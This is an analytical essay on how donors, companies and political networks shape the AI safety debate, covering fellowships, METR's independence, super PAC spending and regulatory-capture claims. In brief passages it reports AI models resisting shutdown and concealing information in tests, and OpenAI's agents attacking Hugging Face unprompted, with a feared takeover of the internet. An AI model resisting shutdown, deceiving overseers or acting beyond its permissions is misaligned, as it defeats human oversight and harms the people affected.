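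Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated its donors or grantees. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, but many experts disputed this.

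The claim that the fellows served AI companies is an inference from these ties, and the companies' disagreement about licensing weakens it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, whatever anyone's motives. That would rule out much of what Horizon was created to do, and perhaps some of what older fellowships do. Zwetsloot's best defence is that Congress has few technical experts of its own and would depend more on company lobbyists without outside fellows.

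### The Tarbell fellowships

The Tarbell Center pays the salaries of reporters it places in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused Tarbell of using its donors' money to spread their fears. The donors include Coefficient, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tarbell says that Coefficient provided most of its funding as of 2025.

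The newspaper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. But many of the articles it listed were about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bias in AI models, and the energy used by data centres. These are the present harms that Gebru and other critics accuse effective altruists of neglecting. The newspaper did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters in the same newsrooms, and reporters tend to write about what goes wrong, so it is hard to say how much of the negative coverage resulted from the funding.

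Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that fellows and newsrooms had complete autonomy from Tarbell and that Tarbell was independent of its donors. The most awkward case involved a fellow at NBC who reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics. One of those critics was the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. NBC disclosed the funding.

NBC later covered Humans First, a group that promoted AI safety to conservatives. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to effective altruism, complained that Tarbell paid the reporter's salary and that the article was sympathetic. But by the newsletter's own account, the article confirmed that staff at the Center for AI Safety had founded the group. That connection was unflattering to the center, which shares a major donor with Tarbell.

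Donors who pay for a reporting job affect coverage even when the newsroom keeps its editorial independence. According to the Washington Examiner, NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. The fellowship grew from 7 reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025, so there is probably more reporting on AI than there would have been without the donors, even if the donors never see an article before publication.

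### METR and its donors

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that frontier AI companies admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access who would check safety practices and report incidents. He named METR as an example. Two days later the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed in a post on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success and therefore could not judge the company. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos wrote about it.

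Bass argued that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, most of its portfolio. He said the foundation was the dominant funder of METR's wider network, and that METR could not risk a fall in Anthropic's share price. In his view, the same money paid for alarming journalism through Tarbell, so Anthropic's growth would finance ever louder warnings whether or not the danger had grown. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

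Bass is right that Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares, which Moskovitz has confirmed, and that Good Ventures is Coefficient's main partner. But the $7.7 billion that Bass presented as the stake's known value is what it would be worth at the top of Forbes's range. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing. If its other assets are still worth about that much, even a $7.7 billion stake would be roughly 43% of the total, which is large but not a majority.

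The link to METR is weaker still. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, does not include Coefficient or Good Ventures, but it does include pooled funds such as Longview's, whose donors may own AI shares. METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to Protos, METR's conflict-of-interest policy also says that it has never been paid for assessments that identify a company. So Anthropic does not pay METR in any ordinary sense, but METR uses large amounts of free access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and would struggle to do its work without it.

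Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a better case against METR, one that does not depend on whether donors own shares in AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR also has a small staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

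METR's published work is the best evidence of how it behaves. In an early 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey of model use that Anthropic relied on was too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR still judged the argument inadequate in the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

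The review is good evidence that METR can embarrass Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence that it would contradict the company on a decision worth billions, because the two agreed about the actual risk. A harder test would be whether METR judges similar faults at Anthropic and OpenAI equally severely, or whether it ever advises against releasing a model that Anthropic wants to sell.

The alternatives to donor funding create conflicts of interest too. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment, as evaluators in established industries do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Bass's remark about the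 payroll fits Accenture much better than METR. An evaluator paid by the company it judges risks losing a customer if it is too critical. METR avoids that problem by refusing payment, but it relies on donors instead.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of that standard, but its need for free access makes its operational independence doubtful.

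### The campaign of 2026

The attack on METR was part of a wider campaign. Earlier in 2026, The Dossier published its articles about Humans First. David Sacks shared them and called the group "a censorship power play", and Elon Musk amplified the post. Sacks called the whole network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The campaign grew rapidly after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and Amodei called for slower development four days later. DataRepublican recounts in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* how Bass and other right-wing writers on X began tracing donations and kept finding links to effective altruism. Within days, officials were also criticising effective altruism. An account of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *P(doom)* (Mathur,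 2026) reports that on 16 September an account linked to the department posted that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complaining about effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, calling its ideology "dangerous". They report that the administration feared a slowdown would help China and hurt the stock market.

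In the week of 21 September a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House, so later references to "a White House memo" are misleading. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Amodei as one of the builders of its network, and described his family's connections as "the Anthropic knot". The memo also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its concern for animal welfare. That accusation has no bearing on whether an AI system can escape control, though it may be effective politics.

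ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that Trump called the risk from AI a hoax. It also quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, who likened concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because in both, a small enlightened group claims the right to restrain everyone else. His comparison raises a fair question about who should decide on restrictions, but it does not address whether the danger exists.

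Some of the hostility came from outside Trump's camp. Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's share sale would send billions of dollars to a movement Torres considers a dangerous cult. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that the philosophy gives very rich people a moral excuse for amassing wealth and power, though it acknowledged that some effective altruists fund worthwhile projects. A Democratic donor who told Axios that the movement's claims about AI safety were "bullshit" had invested in an AI company, and so had a financial stake of their own.

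Effective altruists answered mainly by trying to explain themselves. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them. He denied that effective altruism was the same as AI safety and said global health had received much more money for years. Others stressed that the movement has no leader and its members disagree.

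Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with the term. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that one co-founder published a post in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist, and that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026. People may leave a movement or dislike its name, but the ties were real, and critics can expose any attempt to play them down.

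### Ties and coordination

Many of the accusations use a documented connection to allege an undocumented plan. The Stanford Review, for example, claims that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, using a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, an open letter by AI company employees, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

Some of the coordination it describes is documented. Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, openly gave organisational support to the employees' letter. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, so he must have arranged the publicity in advance. Campaigners and people who resign in protest normally do this, and it does not show that anyone planned the whole series of events, which began with an attack that OpenAI's own systems carried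 out.

The rest of the case consists largely of friendships, former employers, old romantic relationships and accounts on the same forum. In a small field, an investigator will find such ties whether or not there is a plan. Suppose that 30% of the people who might comment on AI safety have some link to effective altruism, and that six of them comment independently. The chance that at least one has a link is

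$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^6 \approx 88\%$$

If investigators also count links through a spouse, a former colleague or a shared donor, the chance of finding a connection is close to 100%, so finding one is weak evidence of a plan. Shared drafts, instructions from a donor, or payments that depended on a particular message would be much stronger evidence.

Ties between organisations can still compromise their independence even if nobody planned it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines twelve organisations that jointly published standards for embedded evaluators, including that they be "meaningfully independent". It finds the same people at several of the organisations. For instance, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Guidelight's chief executive had worked at OpenAI, CSET and Longview, and had co-founded the Forecasting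 Research Institute. Bak-Coleman regards claims that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, so he is hardly neutral, but anyone can check these careers. Agreement among several of these organisations counts for less than agreement among the same number of groups with separate staff and donors.

### Which views the money leaves out

Funders may have changed the balance of opinion by choosing whom to support, even if nobody coordinated. The table of grants gives some reason to suspect this. Most recipients work on catastrophic risks or train people who may go on to do so. Few are likely to employ someone who thinks, as LeCun does, that fear of extinction is misguided, or, as Gebru does, that it is a distraction. Horizon's 2022 document is more direct evidence because it listed an interest in catastrophic risk among the things that could count in a candidate's favor.

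Other evidence suggests that funding did not depend on predicting catastrophe. Levine said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy supported many people in AI policy who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. CSET's spokeswoman said some of its researchers emphasised present harms. According to The Stanford Review, Coefficient provides most of the money for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose 2022 tournament produced the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, which sceptics often cite. Coefficient kept supporting the institute, which it would not have done if it wanted only alarming results.

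Warnings about AI risk began before the philanthropic money arrived. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligent AI since the 2000s, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Moskovitz and Tuna made their early gift of $1 million to the Future of Life Institute around 2015, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. Berger says he was sceptical about AI as a cause when he joined the organisation more than a decade ago. Bass's theory that Anthropic's rising value drives the warnings therefore cannot explain how the warnings began, or why donors with a Facebook fortune built much of the field before Anthropic's shares were worth much. The theory may explain more in future if Anthropic's founders and employees become the field's main donors.

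The money clearly increased the number of people who could work on the problem full time and reach an audience in Congress or the press. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in October 2026, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He meant this as praise, but it is close to what critics allege. The number of organisations that warn about AI partly reflects what a few donors care about. A listener learns more from people who came to share the fear without depending on those donors, such as Hinton, who had a long career in universities and at Google.

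## Company money in research and politics

Hinton did not need money from donors worried about AI risk, but Google paid him a salary for a decade. Technology companies have also paid many of the professors whom journalists and legislators treat as independent experts. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to find out how many.

### Professors with company ties

"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It recorded any grant or award from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. A wider count added company-funded graduate study and past jobs at the companies, including internships. In the table, the first percentage is out of the professors whose websites gave enough information to tell, and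 the percentage in brackets is out of all professors in the group.

| Professors | Number | Company grant or award | Any company tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% (29%) | 84% (47%) |
| Work on AI | 135 | 58% (36%) | 88% (56%) |
| Published on AI ethics since 2015 | 49 | 58% (39%) | 97% (65%) |

The 97% figure represents 32 of 33 people and excludes 16 others whose websites had too little information to determine whether they had a tie. Even if none of those 16 did, the share would still be 65%.

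Ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI professors to have a company grant or award, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out people who study AI's harms. The companies may just have been funding AI research in general, and Abdalla and Abdalla included the middle row because of that possibility.

More importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla recorded only professors' ties, not their conclusions, so they could not compare the views of funded and unfunded professors. Even if they had recorded both, only one of the 33 ethics researchers had no ties, so they would have had almost nobody to compare the others with. The passive-smoking study by Barnes and Bero recorded both the reviewers' ties and their verdicts, and could therefore show that the two went together.

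Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison of large technology companies with tobacco companies is mainly a guide to what to look for. Tobacco companies funded universities to improve their own image, influence the universities' decisions, steer researchers' questions and find sympathetic academics. Abdalla and Abdalla found possible parallels in the technology industry for each of these aims. From 2015 to 2019, for example, only one ethics workshop at NeurIPS had no organiser with ties to a large technology company, and that workshop's organisers included four heads of AI at big banks. But Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to manipulate academics. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, and nobody has comparable documents for the technology industry as a whole.

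Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers could not see how funding might influence them. The choice may have helped those readers understand, but disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google. Abdalla and Abdalla name several differences between the two industries: most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, the harm they do is harder to trace than a death from lung cancer, and critics often need the companies' permission to study their systems.

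The study was also about the ethics of existing AI, such as bias and fairness. It does not show whether company money makes professors more or less worried about extinction.

### Newer studies

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a later study, counted both the ties that authors declared and undeclared ties found through its own search. About 14% of authors had ties to Meta, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all industry investment, by the study's measure. This concentration may mean that companies pick a few favoured researchers, though they may also pick the most productive ones. The figures are for social media research and may not apply to AI.

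*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) is closer to the subject, since natural language processing (NLP) is the field that produced language models. It classes a paper as industry work if at least one author has an industry affiliation. This rule is easy to apply to 25 years of papers, but it misses a paper by a professor whose only industry tie is a large company grant, and it counts a paper by nine academics and one company employee as industry work.

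*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an influential 2024 article urging governments to base AI policy on evidence did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five were Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. Future regulation might affect all of these companies. The affiliations were not secret, but a legislator would not have learned of them from the article. Readers can assess the article's main argument for themselves, so the omission matters more for its authors' judgement of how much evidence already exists.

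### Two political networks

Companies and investors spend money on AI policy more openly in elections. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates directly. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Its advertisements often don't mention AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the group planned to campaign on issues such as jobs and immigration because a similar strategy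 had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use either donation to influence an election. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, which can spend money on elections. Anthropic's restricted gifts could still increase election spending, because a group that already planned to spend $20 million on public education can use a $20 million gift for that purpose and spend the money it had set aside on elections.

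Both networks depend on a few sources, Leading the Future much more so than Public First Action. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so its share was at most a quarter, and at most about 40% after its second gift. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) summarises Leading the Future's official filings, which show receipts of nearly $76 million by 14 October. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about $75 million, so three households appear to have supplied almost all of it.

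News reports often say Leading the Future raised $125 million, but Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries as 2026 midterms heat up* (2026) describes that figure as commitments to the group and associated organisations.

Neither network is fully open about its money. Public First Action can keep its donors anonymous. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that over $30 million of Leading the Future's money passed through recently formed Delaware companies. One watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

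In February Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of safeguards. By November the side it backed had apparently spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts Public First's spending on the midterm elections at over $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at at least $54 million. Stan's combined figure of $79 million covers only House and Senate seats.

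The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not clearly gain an ally. After an outcry from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million.

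Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. These rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before election day that only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Even the winners may not do what donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

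### Why the totals are hard to compare

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. The center campaigns for tighter rules on political money. The total includes gifts to both networks, so it does not show how much the industry spent opposing regulation.

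Comparing that total with philanthropic spending on AI safety is also misleading, because most of the philanthropic money pays for research, salaries and fellowships, and American charities cannot pay for election campaigns. The closest comparison is between Anthropic's $40 million for public education and policy work and Coefficient Giving's grants to policy organisations, such as the $42 million it gave CSET in 2021. The amounts are similar, though CSET does research and Public First Action does advocacy.

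Donors' total political giving is also a poor measure of spending on AI policy. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, gave $486 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). All three presumably gave for many reasons besides AI.

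Some company philanthropy also has little to do with the dispute. OpenAI's foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits in 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) lists job training, AI literacy and mental health support for veterans among the purposes. Such grants may earn OpenAI goodwill, but they give recipients little reason to take a position on extinction risk.

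### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI suggested that its critics might have hidden funders. Musk, who had challenged its plan to restructure, was suing the company, and it used the case to subpoena documents or testimony. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that the subpoenas covered donor information and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also asked the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, for its communications with journalists and lawmakers. The group's only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. Encode, a nonprofit that had supported an AI safety bill in California, received one subpoena, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin received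 another.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether critics had coordinated with Musk and who was paying for their campaigns. He pointed out that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he called the method of delivering the subpoenas standard and denied that OpenAI had opposed the California bill.

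The nonprofits called this intimidation. Six of the seven had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. Johnston said his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he also said insurers had refused to cover the group after reading about the subpoena.

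OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was secretly funding the groups, because he runs a competing company and readers should know about such a conflict of interest. But OpenAI didn't need a group's correspondence with journalists to find out who funded the group. The people who denied that Musk funded them had an interest in doing so, though a false denial would have been risky while OpenAI was demanding documents that could expose it.

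A hidden funder would not have disproved the Midas Project's criticism of OpenAI either. The group had published a 50-page report on the company's history, which readers could compare with the public record whoever had paid for it. Years earlier, according to Abdalla and Abdalla, Google had similarly questioned the work of a group called Campaign for Accountability solely because Oracle, a company with an interest in harming Google, had funded it. They observe that Google thereby accepted that a company's money can bias outside research.

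### Sceptics with a stake

The charge that sceptics are protecting their investments is strongest against Andreessen. His firm has billions of dollars in AI companies, including a stake in OpenAI, and strict regulation could reduce their value. His $25 million gift may well be sincere, but it does not go against his financial interest, because it is small beside the investments it could protect. Sacks also comes from venture capital, as a co-founder of Craft Ventures. Joe Lonsdale, another donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir, whose chief technology officer compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

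Scientists with companies are harder to judge. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he has a financial interest in people believing that language models are a dead end. He was already saying so years before he founded the company, so he cannot have formed the view because of its money. Investors may still have backed him because they liked his views, and their money now helps him promote them. His financial interest in the debate over extinction is less clear. Fear of AI could bring rules that burden his company, but a company could also profit from that fear by selling systems it describes as safer. Ng has a more direct interest in reassuring people about AI, because he runs a fund that creates AI start-ups and joined Amazon's board in 2024.

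The charge fits Gebru, Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor much less well. None of them is known for owning a large stake in an AI company. Like people who warn about AI, they may gain from books, speaking fees or grants, but these financial interests are far smaller than a venture capital portfolio. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models.

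### Which answer company money favours

Anthropic funds a group that wants stronger safeguards, so company money does not always favour reassurance. Alarm is probably not always good for business either, since OpenAI's president and investors are not funding it. Sacks argues that Anthropic funds the group because it wants regulatory capture.

Each funder may support whatever suits its market position. Investors with shares in many start-ups have good reason to prefer light rules. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers, who may like a supplier with a reputation for caution. Amodei has also supported a ban on selling powerful chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) describes the political contest largely as a rivalry between Anthropic and the camp around OpenAI.

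This theory probably explains some of the spending, but it could be used to explain almost anything a company does. It also doesn't easily explain why Brockman and Amodei gave money to opposite sides. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, investors value each at close to $1 trillion, and laws on the most advanced models would apply to both. Differences in belief, or in what each company's employees will tolerate, may explain the opposing donations better than differences in market position.

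NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI", and neither campaigns to stop its development. Companies have funded a dispute over how strictly to regulate an industry that both sides want to grow. People who want a halt, and those who think the technology is mostly hype, have to look for funding elsewhere.

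## What company insiders gain and lose by warning

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a warning about extinction while raising money to build more powerful AI. Some critics call the warnings advertising, others call them a bid for regulatory capture, and either explanation could be right without the other.

### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in an essay that Vice later discussed on a podcast. LeCun (2023) recommended the essay and summarised criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and mirrors its promoters' hype. Vinsel was mainly criticising writers who took companies' boasts at face value and built nightmares on them. A critic who wants to turn his idea against executives needs four claims:

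- Calling a system dangerous makes it sound powerful.
- Investors and customers pay more for a system that sounds powerful.
- The company gains more from this than it loses by alarming regulators, the public and its own staff.
- The executives would say less about the danger if there were no money in it.

Calling a system dangerous makes it sound powerful when the danger is also the selling point. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complains that Anthropic's leaders publicly warn about AI that improves itself while telling investors that it is their "competitive advantage". But other warnings describe defects. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that during tests its models had tried to resist shutdown and conceal information, which is unlikely to appeal to a bank choosing software.

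Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 comes closest to testing whether investors reward warnings about AI. The prospectus mentioned concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* reports that investors wanted seven times as many shares as were available. The next day the price fell about 9% amid a wider sell-off. The investors quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* talked about high valuations and heavy spending, and did not mention safety.

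The warnings did not scare investors away, but that doesn't mean they attracted any. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast and would have drawn buyers anyway. The warnings in the prospectus are also poor evidence of salesmanship, because securities law requires companies to disclose risks. John Coffee, a securities lawyer quoted in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, adds that disclosure limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes.

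In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Neither man can have invented the worry to sell a product he did not yet have, although an old and sincere worry can still help a founder recruit staff and raise money.

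Altman has also been inconsistent, which should trouble both sides. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he left out the threat of human extinction and listed milder concerns such as privacy and disinformation. If he profited from talk of extinction, he would hardly have left it out. But two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, so he wasn't simply telling every audience what he believed either.

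The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes another argument against the advertising theory. He says that AI companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mainly through cultural pressure, and that they would not do so if such talk helped sales. This argument has some force, but most companies want to control what their staff say in public, and a company could welcome its chief executive's carefully worded warnings but not an engineer's blunt ones.

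### Rules that only large companies can afford

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the legal shops had to close. Fortune (2023) describes how Andreessen applied the idea to AI, with Prohibition as his example. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are company heads who want a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors (essay quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

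On 14 October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In May 2025, Sacks had called loss of control a legitimate worry, though one that people were hyping far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

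The charge is true only if warnings make regulation more likely, which they probably do. The regulation must also hurt small competitors more than the company that issued the warning, and the company must be warning for that reason.

Some rules hurt small companies more because they cost every company roughly the same amount. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, or $200 million a year. If a law made every developer spend that much, the cost would be 0.5% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $40 billion and twice the annual revenue of one with sales of $100 million. A small developer could presumably hire a cheaper evaluator, but the burden would still be heavier relative to its revenue.

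Exemptions can remove much of this problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the federal rules that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would exempt a start-up that builds products on somebody else's model but still cover the competitor a bootlegger would worry about most, a start-up about to catch up with Anthropic.

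Other rules mainly cause delay. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next generation. Only a company that already has such a model would have to wait, so companies behind it could use the time to catch up. Sacks's later criticism mixes the two kinds of burden. In August 2026 he compared federal testing of new models to a queue at the DMV, the American driver-licensing office, and said it would both slow the industry "horribly" and lead to pure regulatory capture. But a delay before every release would most hurt the companies with the most valuable models to release.

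The theory that AI companies warn of danger because they expect to profit from regulation fits Anthropic's lobbying better than the industry's. Altman asked Congress for licences in May 2023, but Time reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Companies that expected to profit from such rules would have welcomed the bill. OpenAI's president is also funding a political campaign for light regulation.

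Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It has also changed its mind about how much power governments should have over AI companies. Clark opposed licensing in 2023, when Anthropic was a small challenger. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the two leaders, and Amodei asked for government powers to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The change suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but it would also be a reasonable response to three years of rapid progress, and the change alone doesn't show which was the reason.

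### Two readings of Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower AI development. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

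Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei said he was not proposing to halt training.

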